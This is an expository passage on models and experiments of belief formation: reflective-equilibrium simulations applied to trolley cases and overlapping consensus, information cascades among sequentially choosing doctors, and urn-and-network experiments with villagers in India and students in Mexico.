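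People's biases may also differ. Suppose person i's attraction is towards hᵢ and everyone can hear everyone else. Once opinions settle, their mean m must equal the average of aᵢhᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)m over the whole group. This gives

m = (a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ).

Each person's target therefore counts in proportion to how strongly it attracts that person, regardless of how accurate it is.

For example, suppose the truth is 0.5, everyone has an attraction of 0.1 and a bound of 0.1, and there are two equally large communities, one drawn to 0.3 and the other to 0.7. If everyone starts at 0.5, the communities settle at 0.48 and 0.52, close to the truth only because their biases cancel. If the first community were four times as large as the second, they would settle at about 0.37 and 0.41. If each community instead starts at its own target, they never influence each other and stay 0.4 apart,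 so when targets differ, where people end up can again depend on where they start.

Weighing the ox would expose a shared bias about its weight. If people from many moral traditions all converged on 0.7, an observer could reasonably infer that something was drawing them there, but not whether it was the truth or a shared bias, because the model would produce the same opinions in either case. Divergence can be more informative. If a question has only one right answer and communities that reason carefully are drawn to different answers, at least one of them is being drawn to something other than the truth.

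## Simulations of one person reaching reflective equilibrium

In most of the models so far, people change their opinions because they hear from others or observe something new. A person can also revise her views just by thinking them through. The best-known account of this goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who described it in 1955 for rules of inference. John Rawls later applied it to justice and named it reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgments she accepts, looks for principles that explain them, and adjusts each in light of the other until they fit.

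Since Peter Singer's criticism of Rawls in 1974, philosophers have objected that people who start with different judgments may follow this method faithfully and still reach different views. For a long time, neither side had a version of the method precise enough to test.

### A score for judgments and principles

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) present a formal model of reflective equilibrium in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. The model has a fixed list of sentences on some topic, their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments are the sentences she currently accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may still be inconsistent given the arguments. Her theory is a fully consistent set of sentences, called its principles, and the theory's content is everything that follows from them. Commitments need not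 concern particular cases, so the same sentence can be both a commitment and a principle. This fits Rawls's view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, that people have considered judgments at every level of generality.

A score measures how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

score = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness.

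The three weights sum to 1. Each of the three measures equals 1 − x², where x is a shortfall:

- For account, x is the misfit between the commitments and the theory's content, divided by the number of sentences on the list (not counting negations). A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to the misfit. Something the theory implies but the person has no view on adds 0.3.
- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with a single principle therefore gets the full mark.
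- For faithfulness, x is the number of starting commitments the person has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences on the list. New commitments cost nothing.

The person first chooses the theory that scores highest with her starting commitments. She then holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that score highest with it. She alternates between these two steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them, and otherwise picks one at random.

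### Three judgments about trolleys

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences from the philosophical debate about trolley cases:

1. A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to save five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.
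4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2. Suppose someone accepts sentences 1, 2 and 3, has no view on sentence 4, and weights account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10. These are her best options for a first theory.

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 4 | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
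| Sentences 1, 2 and 3 | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| Sentences 1 and 2 | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.903 |

Sentence 4 scores highest and becomes her theory because it covers two of her judgments with a single principle, although it contradicts the third. She then reconsiders her commitments. If she accepts sentence 4 and keeps her view that the bystander may divert the trolley, her score is 0.966. If she reverses that view, faithfulness falls to 0.938 but account rises to 1, and her score is 0.994. So she reverses it, after which neither her theory nor her commitments change.

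The result depends on the weights. With weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, which Freivogel also tried in his wider simulations, simplicity counts for much less. The theory that just lists her three judgments scores 0.972, and sentence 4 scores 0.951. She adopts the list, keeps all three judgments and rejects sentence 4. Two people with identical starting judgments but different weights can therefore end up contradicting each other about the trolley, although both have followed the method perfectly. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether people may choose their own.

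### Why the process stops, and where

The process always reaches a fixed point. A person changes her theory or her commitments only when the change raises her score, so she can never return to an earlier combination of theory and commitments, which would have a lower score. Because a finite list of sentences allows only finitely many combinations, she must eventually stop.

She may stop short of the best combination of theory and commitments, called a global optimum, because she adjusts the two separately and can get stuck where only changing both at once would help. Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations with random starting commitments on a list of seven sentences, and 95% of the fixed points were global optima. In 75% of those, the commitments also matched the theory's content exactly, making the state a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures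 were 88% and 65%.

The same person can also reach different full equilibria from the same start. In another of their examples, she starts with five judgments, and there are two incompatible principles. Each principle implies three of the judgments, contradicts one and leaves one open. Two theories tie for best at the first step, each combining one principle with the judgment it leaves open, so she picks one at random. Two steps later she drops the extra judgment from her theory and then from her commitments, which leaves a single principle. If she had picked the other theory, she would have ended with the opposite view on both principles and on two of her original judgments. Anyone who wanted to act on her extrapolated values would have to choose between the two sets.

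### Whether two people end in the same place

Freivogel measured how often such things happen. He generated 13,000 random sets of five to eight arguments, each set connecting seven sentences, and gave each set two random lists of starting commitments. That made 26,000 setups, or 13,000 pairs of people who face the same arguments but start with different views. He counted only full equilibria, reasoning that critics can't blame the method for the results of applying it imperfectly.

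Of the 26,000 setups, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those led to exactly one. So when the method worked as intended, it gave one person a single answer about 77% of the time. In 2,444 pairs, each person had a single full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs, or about 27%, it was the same one. That is substantial agreement for people with randomly chosen views, but most pairs still reached different equilibria.

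Two people can end up with different commitments without contradicting each other, because one may have no view on something the other accepts. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction, given the arguments. Among pairs in which both people reached a full equilibrium, the share with compatible commitments rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Of the pairs that started compatible, 17% became incompatible. This happened when only clumsy theories could fit both people's judgments, so each person chose a neater theory that contradicted the other's.

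The rise from 7% to 31% overstates how far people moved towards each other, because some of it comes from people clearing up their own contradictions. Random starting commitments often contradict one another, and a person with contradictory commitments counts as incompatible with everyone. A measure that compares commitments sentence by sentence avoids this problem. On that measure, average similarity rose more modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

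Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights. The table gives the share of people with a single answer among those who reached a full equilibrium, the share of pairs with the same answer among pairs with single answers, and the share of compatible pairs. The starting figures for compatible pairs differ because each row covers only the pairs in which both people reached full equilibria with that row's weights.

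| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | Single answer | Shared answer | Compatible at start | Compatible at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% | 23% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% | 31% |

People agreed most when systematicity had the greatest weight, and least when systematicity had little weight and faithfulness had a lot. Freivogel's explanation is that few theories are both simple and broad, so people who want such a theory have fewer to choose from. That seems right, but it also means much of the agreement comes from a shared preference for simple theories. Two people with that preference may agree on a simple theory even if the truth about the topic is complicated.

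In a second set of simulations, Freivogel took 30 random sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible lists of starting commitments on each. In the median case, 870 of these lists led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them, so the method removes a great deal of variety. But in all 30 cases, every sentence under consideration was accepted in some full equilibrium and rejected in another, depending on the starting commitments.

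### Considering one case at a time

The people in these simulations start with every relevant sentence available to them. In practice, philosophers often think of a new case, notice that it conflicts with their principle, and have to decide what to do. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled this kind of reflection. A case is a string of yes-or-no features. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features in which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. Some cases come with an intuition about whether the rule should cover them.

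A person takes the cases in turn. If she has no intuition about a case, she follows her rule. If her intuition conflicts with the rule, she can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the central case, or change the tolerance. She never reopens a case she has already decided, and she loses her intuition about any case she postpones, so she always reaches an equilibrium eventually.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal want to know which statements count as wrongful lies. They consider four features: the speaker knows the statement is false, means to deceive, gains by it and harms the listener. All three begin with the rule that a wrongful lie has at least three of these features. They first consider a deliberate deception that gains the speaker nothing and harms nobody, and all three feel that it is a wrongful lie.

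Ana raises her tolerance, so that two features may be missing. Ben keeps his tolerance but changes his central case to a profitable deception that harms nobody. Cal decides that his intuition was mistaken. If they have no other intuitions, Ana counts 11 of the 16 possible cases as wrongful lies, while Ben and Cal each count five. Any two of them disagree about six cases, although they all started with the same rule and intuition and considered the same case.

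Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people, each thinking alone about cases with five features. Such cases allow 128 equilibria, besides the trivial ones that accept or reject everything. When people began with different rules, each group ended with close to ten different equilibria on average, so almost nobody agreed. Even when the other settings most favoured agreement, these groups averaged more equilibria than groups with a common starting rule did under the least favourable settings.

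Starting from the same rule wasn't enough to make people converge, however. People diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and the rule was another chance to choose differently. People who usually changed their tolerance stayed closer together than people who usually changed their central case, because there are fewer tolerances to choose from. But some of them lowered their tolerance so far that their rule no longer covered anything, not even its own central case.

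The groups that converged best shared a starting rule, a usual way of resolving conflicts, a ranking of which features matter most, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases. These groups usually ended with few equilibria, but they could still diverge because people with the same habits sometimes made different choices. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to have so much in common. They also found that the disagreements were not mostly near misses.

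In some simulations, people felt that a case should fall under the rule only if it had a particular feature. This pattern in their intuitions increased agreement when they had intuitions about 2% of cases, but the benefit had disappeared by 10%, which is only about three of the 32 possible cases. The form of the rules may partly explain this. Any rule with some tolerance covers cases that differ from its central case in any one feature, so it always covers some cases that lack the required feature. People in the model therefore couldn't adopt a rule that respected the pattern, even if all their intuitions did.

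Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that their simplifications make equilibrium easier to reach, so real people should find it harder to agree. This argument is convincing for individuals but less so for groups. The ban on reopening decided cases guarantees that each person will settle, but also makes every early choice permanent. If Ana and Ben could return to their first case, they might now decide it differently, and some of their disagreement might disappear.

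### Agreeing on justice from different starting points

Rawls came to think that citizens of a free society would always disagree about religion and morality. He hoped they could still accept the same political conception of justice, each for reasons within their own moral doctrine. He called it an overlapping consensus when all or most citizens do so and each is in reflective equilibrium.

Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, used a version of the 2021 model to ask when this is likely. His list has 17 sentences: four comprehensive doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one political conception of justice. Each doctrine implies some of the everyday judgments and contradicts others. People start with random everyday judgments. Lohse varied how the doctrines related to the political conception and simulated 70,000 processes of reflection.

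When all four doctrines implied the conception, 74.5% of the processes ended with the person accepting it. The figure was 32.7% when two doctrines implied it and the other two had no bearing on it, and a similar 37.6% when the other two contradicted it. When no doctrine had a bearing on the conception, nobody accepted it. This fits Rawls's assumption that a consensus needs doctrines that positively support the conception. Lohse finds this requirement worrying because it is a lot to ask of a diverse society.

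Lohse points out that the design largely explains this result. Nobody starts with a commitment to the political conception, and no everyday judgment supports it directly, so the doctrines are the only reason to accept it. He suggests adding judgments about political matters, which could lead people to accept the conception even if their doctrine has no bearing on it. He also suggests adding rival conceptions, which would probably make agreement harder. Until someone runs simulations with these additions, the study is better evidence about how the model works than about Rawls's hypothesis.

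### Longer lists and other versions of the model

Seven or even 17 sentences are very few for representing a moral outlook. Freivogel mentions that one philosopher's detailed application of the method to a precautionary principle would need more than a hundred. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each sentence, so a hundred sentences allow 3¹⁰⁰ sets of commitments, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many for any computer to compare. Freivogel expects longer lists to produce more ties and therefore more equilibria.

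Lohse's version changes only one sentence at a time, so with 20 sentences a person chooses among 40 possible changes instead of about 3.5 billion sets of commitments. This is also closer to how people think, but it makes the person more likely to get stuck before reaching the best combination. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared the original model with three variants. They report in their *Summary* that simulated people who make only small changes reach the best combination less often than those who consider every option, and that they reach it less often as the list of sentences gets longer.

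Freivogel and Cacean also found that the behaviour of all four versions depends heavily on the weights and the length of the list, so they draw no general conclusion about which version performs best. The proof that the original process stops applies to any finite list and any weights, as does the possibility of several equilibria. The percentages are much less secure. Freivogel's 27% figure for shared answers comes from random arguments among seven sentences with no content, and real moral arguments may connect people's judgments more tightly or more loosely.

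The models also leave out some of what makes reflection useful. In the 2021 model, every commitment counts equally, so the person in the trolley example can't be more certain about the bridge than about the switch. She also can't think of a new principle or discover a new argument, because the list and the arguments never change. Someone who noticed a relevant difference between diverting a trolley and pushing a man might keep all three of her judgments and still have a simple theory.

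### The no-convergence objection

The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify anyone's views, partly because people who use it needn't come to agree. They describe a line of thought on which a good method should lead rational people who follow it perfectly to agree over time. For the sake of argument, they accepted that each person would reach a single equilibrium, and attributed the differences between people to their starting points. The simulations cast doubt on that assumption, because ties in the 2021 model and choices about how to resolve conflicts in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's can lead people who start with exactly the same views to different ones.

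Other critics have made the stronger claim that the method allows anything at all. One version is that there may be as many equilibria as starting points. Freivogel's reduction from 870 to 22 is good evidence against this, at least for his small examples. Another version is that one person could justify any belief and someone else its opposite. Freivogel's simulations support this version, because every sentence appeared in some full equilibrium, and so did its negation.

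Freivogel replies that uniqueness is too much to demand. He recommends a pluralist view, on which several incompatible outlooks can each be justified relative to a person's situation. That situation consists of her starting commitments, the arguments she faces and how she weighs simplicity against the other aims. It still rules out a great deal, since only 8 of 30,879 individual simulations produced a group of equilibria that together included every sentence and its negation. He adds that people who find they have reached opposite conclusions should treat this as a reason to think again.

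The pluralist view is a reasonable account of when a person has thought responsibly. It is less helpful when people must decide something together, because telling both sides of a dispute that they are justified doesn't settle it. The suggestion that they should think again might help, but none of these simulations tests it, because the simulated people never learn one another's conclusions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who talked to one another would agree much sooner, while Freivogel leaves open whether contact would bring consensus or polarisation. If it did bring consensus, the view they agreed on might depend on who listened to whom, as it does under repeated averaging.

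## Experiments on people who choose in sequence, and the theory they test

In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch modelled people who choose one after another. Each person sees the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Perfectly rational people can then all make the same wrong choice, even though their combined evidence is more than enough to get it right.

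### How a cascade starts

In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain the idea with a simple model in which doctors decide in turn whether to adopt a new treatment. The new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each doctor has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, which is right 70% of the time, independently of the other doctors' signals. A doctor who finds both options equally good tosses a coin.

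1. Ana goes first and follows her signal, so everyone can tell from her choice what it was. Say she adopts.
2. If Ben's signal also favours the treatment, he adopts. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If Ben adopts, Cal adopts too, whatever his own signal. He knows that Ana's signal was favourable and that Ben's probably was, and together these outweigh one unfavourable signal.
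4. Cal's choice therefore reveals nothing about his signal. Dora is in exactly the position he was in, and so is everyone after her.

From Cal onwards, the doctors are in an information cascade, meaning each does best to make the same choice as Ana and Ben, whatever their own signal is. If Ben had rejected the treatment, his signal would have cancelled out Ana's, and Cal would have followed his own signal, as Ana did.

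If Ana and Ben both adopt the treatment, Cal, who chooses third, would copy them even if his own signal were unfavourable. Ana and Ben both adopt with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595 if the treatment is better, and with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195 if it is worse. Once they have adopted, the odds are about 3 to 1 that it is better. An unfavourable signal divides those odds by 7/3, leaving them at about 1.3 to 1, so Cal would still be 57% confident that the treatment is better.

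### How often everyone gets it wrong

After two doctors, a cascade on the right choice has started with probability 0.595 and one on the wrong choice with probability 0.195. With probability 0.21 no cascade has started, and the next two doctors face the same chances. The probability that ten doctors pass without a cascade is about 1 in 2,400. In the long run, the probability of a cascade on the right choice is 0.595/0.79, or about 75%, so about a quarter of sequences end in a cascade on the wrong one.

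That is only slightly better than the 70% each doctor would achieve alone. If 25 doctors pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time. Watching others barely helps when signals are weaker. If each signal is right 55% of the time, a long sequence ends on the right choice about 57% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that people who see only others' choices always get less than half of the improvement they would get from seeing everyone's signals.

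The outcome also depends on the order of the signals. Everyone adopts the treatment if the first two signals are favourable and the next two unfavourable, but everyone rejects it if the same four signals arrive in reverse order.

A slightly better-informed leader can make the group less accurate. If everyone knew that Ana's signal was right 71% of the time, Ben would copy her even against his own signal, and so would everyone else. The whole profession would then be right 71% of the time instead of 75%. An announcement to all the doctors at the start would do the same harm if it were no more reliable than Ana's signal. Some institutions guard against this by having their most senior members speak last. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority.

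The figure of one quarter depends on what people do when they are undecided. In another version of the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that undecided people follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin. Ben's choice then always reveals his signal, and the share of sequences that end on the wrong choice falls to 0.09/0.58, or about 16%.

### Why public news can break a cascade

The thousandth doctor in a cascade knows no more than Cal did, because Cal's choice and those after it carried no information. She still puts the odds at about 3 to 1. If a journal then publishes one unfavourable result, no more reliable than a single doctor's signal, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1 and the next doctor goes back to following her own signal. A practice that a thousand doctors adopted in a row can therefore collapse after one weak piece of news. If they had adopted it to conform, the size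 of the crowd would have made the practice more stable.

The mere possibility that the facts have changed can have the same effect. Suppose the manufacturer may have altered the drug, and an altered drug is again equally likely to be good or bad. If doctors put the chance of an alteration above 21%, the crowd's choices are weaker evidence than one signal, so the next doctor will rely on her own evidence even if the drug is the same.

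### Why hearing reasons prevents one

If doctors could see the signals behind earlier choices, each new doctor would add to the shared evidence, and the group would almost certainly end up making the right choice. In this model, doctors could achieve the same result by stating only how confident they were. A doctor in the adoption cascade is 88% confident if her signal is favourable and 57% if it isn't. She adopts either way, but the next doctor could infer her signal from her stated confidence.

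Cascades start because a choice between two options is too coarse to reveal the evidence behind it. Adding options doesn't always help, though. Suppose the doctors could also choose a compromise halfway between adopting and rejecting, and the harm from an error grows with the square of its size. Ana would be either 70% or 30% confident in the treatment, and the compromise would be her best choice either way. The same would be true for everyone after her, so nobody would learn anything from anyone else's choice.

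In Banerjee's model, people can choose any number between 0 and 1, but wrong cascades still occur because only the exactly right number earns a payoff. Someone who thinks an earlier person may have found it does better to copy that person's number than to adjust it slightly towards her own evidence, so small differences in evidence don't affect the choices.

### When a wrong consensus gets overturned

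No doctor can have a signal strong enough to outweigh odds of 3 to 1. Smith and Sørensen (1996) proved in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that a group can settle on the wrong choice for good if and only if there is such a limit on the strength of private signals.

Suppose instead that each doctor's signal has its own accuracy, equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, and that only she knows what it is. If the crowd is 90% confident, a doctor will go against it only if her signal disagrees and is more than 90% accurate. This happens 19% of the time if the crowd is wrong and 1% of the time if it is right. When a doctor does go against the crowd, the next one should therefore multiply the odds that the crowd is wrong by 19, from 1:9 to about 2:1, so a single dissenter is enough to reverse the crowd's view.

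People in such a group still end up all making the same choice, which economists call herding, but that choice is the right one. They never enter a cascade, because some possible signal would always change their minds.

The correction may be slow. If the crowd is wrong but 99% confident, only about one doctor in 50 will disagree with it. The condition is also demanding, because it must be possible for someone to have evidence strong enough to outweigh any crowd, and everyone else must know this. But real situations need not be as bad as the 70% example. Bikhchandani and colleagues regard a complete halt to learning as an extreme result, and suggest that in more general settings learning may become very slow instead of stopping.

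In the published version of their paper, Smith and Sørensen (2000) also allowed people to want different things. They found that beliefs can then reach a point where nobody can draw a decisive lesson from past choices, and people with the same preferences keep splitting between two options. Suppose, for example, that half of all patients want the stronger of two drugs and half want the gentler one, and that each has a signal about which drug is stronger that is right 70% of the time. If newcomers can't tell what earlier patients wanted, they learn nothing from those patients' choices, because half of the patients choose each drug whichever one is stronger.

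### The urn experiment

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. One contained two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other contained one *a* and two *b*. The experimenters picked an urn at random and kept it hidden. Six participants took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and announce which urn they thought it came from. Each heard all the earlier predictions but never saw anyone else's ball, and earned money for a correct prediction.

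If the first two predictions match, the third participant's best choice is to make the same prediction, whatever ball she has drawn. Rational cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made them possible.

This is good evidence that ordinary people will ignore their own information when they have reason to. It is weaker evidence that they reason like Bayesians, because in this design someone who counts each earlier prediction and her own ball as one vote, then goes with the majority, will nearly always make the same prediction as someone who applies Bayes' rule.

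### Whether people rely too much on their own evidence

In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind. He worked out the best choice in each situation from how participants had behaved, rather than assuming they had followed the theory. This matters because an earlier choice is worth copying only if the person who made it used her evidence sensibly.

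Weizsäcker found that when following others was the better choice, most people did not do it. The average participant went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. In a 2008 version of the analysis, he calculated that participants in these situations earned 53% of what they could have, only slightly more than they would have by choosing at random.

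Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argued that Weizsäcker's method exaggerated the bias. Participants knew exactly how reliable their signals were, but Weizsäcker estimated that reliability from the draws that happened to occur. In four treatments, his estimates even implied that the first person, who had nobody to follow, should have gone against her own signal. When they applied the method to simulated players who judged the odds correctly but made random slips, those players also seemed to trust themselves too much.

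They then repeated the analysis with the true reliability of the signals, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. About 95% of the data were the same as Weizsäcker's.

| Measure | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How often people followed others when that was the better choice | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of the signal being wrong at which half of people went against it (50% if unbiased) | 68% | 61% |

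People followed their own signals 92% of the time when those signals were the better guide. Their losses were similar in the two situations, as they earned 87% of what they could have when they should have followed others and 93% when they should have followed their own signals. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also mention one of their own experiments, with almost 20,000 observations, in which the bias towards one's own signal nearly disappeared.

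Other experiments have found the opposite mistake. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (2018), participants with high-quality signals watched the choices of people with medium-quality signals. When a few identical choices contradicted their own signal, they followed the crowd more than Bayes' rule warranted. This hurt their results so much that they would have done better without seeing anyone else's choices.

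This may be because people count the same information more than once, as Dora did with her ten colleagues. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker tested this by asking each participant to estimate the sum of everyone's signals so far, including her own. When people moved one at a time, the right method was to add their own signal to the previous person's entry, which already included all the earlier signals. Three quarters of participants did this. The other quarter did not allow for the repetition, which led to too much imitation and made the group's estimates somewhat worse.

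These experiments don't support a general claim that people trust themselves too much or too little. In the pooled experiments, people give their own signal moderately too much weight, though perhaps hardly at all after plenty of practice. They seem more likely to give it too little weight when they see several others in a row make the same choice, probably because some of them treat every choice in the row as new evidence.

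Someone who copies too readily leaves everyone after her with less information. Overrating her own signal may make her do worse herself, but later people learn more from her choice. If Ben slightly overrated his signal, and everyone else knew he would therefore follow it instead of tossing a coin, the long-run chance of the right choice would rise from 75% to about 81%.

### Kidneys and songs

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't see people's private evidence, so they can't be sure that a run of identical choices is a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study of transplant waiting lists in which patients refused good kidneys because earlier patients had refused them. This fits the theory well, since patients see that others refused a kidney but often not why.

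They also cite an experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in which people chose songs to download after seeing what earlier listeners had chosen. The experimenters ran several separate copies of the experiment, and a song's popularity in one copy poorly predicted its popularity in another. So a group's favourites can depend heavily on its first few members, even when every group has the same options. This result is harder to interpret than those of the urn experiments, because a song has no correct rating. People may have copied earlier listeners because they took downloads as evidence of quality, or because they wanted to hear what everyone else was hearing.

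## Experiments on people and language models in networks

In the urn experiments, each participant made one choice, in a fixed order. In ordinary conversation, people hear from the same few friends repeatedly, and much of what they hear repeats something they already know. Someone who averages the opinions they hear counts the repetition as new evidence, while a Bayesian works out what, if anything, is new in it. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the two by choosing a network on which they would make different guesses.

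### Telling averagers from Bayesians

Suppose an experimenter secretly picks one of two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with five blue and two yellow. Seven people each draw a ball in private and put it back, so each person's ball matches the bag's main colour with probability 5/7. In every round, everyone guesses the bag's main colour and then sees only their neighbours' guesses. Ana, Ben and Dora are all neighbours of one another. So are Cal, Dora and Eve, and so are Eve, Finn and Gita. Dora and Eve have four neighbours each, and everyone else has two.

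When people can say only "yellow" or "blue", the natural version of averaging is to follow the majority of the last round's guesses, including one's own. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cal and Dora drew yellow balls and the other three drew blue. The table shows who guesses blue under each rule. It adapts an example from Agranov, Gillen and Persitz's (2024) comment on an experiment described below.

| Round | Everyone follows the majority | Everyone is Bayesian and knows it |
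|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eve, Finn, Gita | Eve, Finn, Gita |
| 2 | Eve, Finn, Gita | Eve, Finn, Gita |
| 3 | Eve, Finn, Gita | Cal, Eve, Finn, Gita |
| 4 | Eve, Finn, Gita | Finn, Gita |
| 5 | Eve, Finn, Gita | Nobody |

The Bayesians learn from guesses that their neighbours don't change. By round 2, Eve knows five draws, including Cal's and Dora's yellow balls. She still guesses blue, so Cal can tell that Finn and Gita both drew blue. From Dora's second guess of yellow, he can tell only that Ana and Ben didn't both draw blue. He therefore puts the probability of blue at 4/7 and switches to it. Dora also works out what Finn and Gita drew. She knows Ana's and Ben's draws too, so she now knows all seven and stays with yellow. Cal and Eve realise this and switch to yellow in round 4. Finn and Gita know that Eve is better informed than they are, so they follow her in round 5.

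Under the majority rule, no one ever changes their guess. Eve hears two neighbours say yellow and two say blue, so her own last guess always breaks the tie. She keeps counting Finn's and Gita's guesses as support, although she has known since round 1 what they drew.

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) call a group like Eve, Finn and Gita a clan, meaning a group in which each member has at least as many neighbours inside as outside. If the members all follow the majority and ever agree on a guess, they keep it forever, because each member's own guess and those of her neighbours in the clan outnumber those of her neighbours outside it.

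The clan gets stuck because its members can exchange only guesses. If people could pass on exact probabilities, even small changes would travel through the network. Chandrasekhar and colleagues show that averaging would then lead large networks to the right answer, if the number of neighbours per person is limited. With yes-or-no guesses, some share of the population stays wrong however large the network grows, as long as small clans remain common and some people follow the majority. When they simulated the majority rule on real networks from 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60% of the time, about 20–25% of households got stuck on the wrong answer on average, and more than 45% did in the worst village.

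### Villagers in India and students in Mexico

Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran the two-bag experiment in 2011 with 665 people from 19 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. In 2017 they repeated it with 350 undergraduates at ITAM, a highly ranked university in Mexico City. Participants played in groups of seven on three networks, chosen because the two rules predict different guesses on them. Each participant saw a drawing of the whole network with her own position marked, and kept a record of her neighbours' past guesses, so the task didn't test memory. Games ended at random, after six rounds on average. Participants earned money if their guess in a randomly chosen round was correct. In India, the prize and the fee for taking part together came to just under a day's wage.

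Participants had an incentive to learn from others, because a single ball is right 71% of the time, while the majority of all seven is right 89% of the time.

The table covers situations in which the two rules disagree. A perfect Bayesian would never do any of these things.

| What participants did | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| A clan kept a wrong guess that Bayesians would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
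| Someone failed to copy a neighbour who knew everything she knew and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Someone who could have worked out the majority of the draws still changed her guess as averaging predicts | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Someone reacted to a neighbour who had nothing new to tell her | 93.1% | 61.4% |

Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated the mix of Bayesians and majority-followers that best explained whole games. In their model, each person is one or the other, and the Bayesians know how common each type is but not who is which. They estimated the share of Bayesians at 10% in India (standard error 13 percentage points) and 50% in Mexico (standard error 18 percentage points). Estimates from individual decisions were 10% in India and 40% in Mexico.

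The Indian result is strong evidence against the idea that people in networks generally reason like perfect Bayesians. The evidence that India and Mexico differ is weaker than the 40-percentage-point gap between their estimates suggests. The standard error of that gap is about 23 points, so chance alone could produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. The rates in the table, especially in the first row, are better evidence of a real difference. Such a difference could come from education, as Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest, or from something else that distinguishes villagers in Karnataka from economics students in Mexico City.

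The model's Bayesians also assume that nobody ever makes a mistake in applying the rule. In round 2, both rules require following the majority of the guesses seen so far, but in both countries participants failed to do so about 13% of the time. By round 4, in 58% of sessions, at least one participant had seen a series of guesses that would be impossible if nobody made such mistakes. A participant who noticed her neighbours' mistakes might reasonably refuse to copy them, and the test would count this as evidence against her being a Bayesian.

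Chandrasekhar and colleagues wanted to allow for mistakes in their Bayesian model but found the calculation infeasible. If working out the guesses of Bayesians who never make mistakes took one second, allowing for mistakes would take about 377 million years. This makes it doubtful that exact Bayesian reasoning realistically describes what people do in such a network.

The second row of the table rests on a claim that is slightly wrong. Chandrasekhar and colleagues had stated that, among Bayesians, anyone should copy a neighbour who is strictly better informed. But Cal has two such neighbours, Dora and Eve, and he can't copy both when they disagree. He would do worse by copying Dora in round 3 or Eve in round 4. Agranov and colleagues prove that copying a neighbour is the best policy only if that neighbour is also better informed than one's other neighbours. The correction affects one position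 in one of the three networks, and they say it leaves the experimental results unchanged.

### Why other experiments seem to conflict

Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv in which people in three-person networks behaved consistently with Bayesian reasoning. But *Networks* (2016), a survey of the economics of networks, cites a 2008 paper by the same economists as evidence that people are far from rational even in very small and simple networks.

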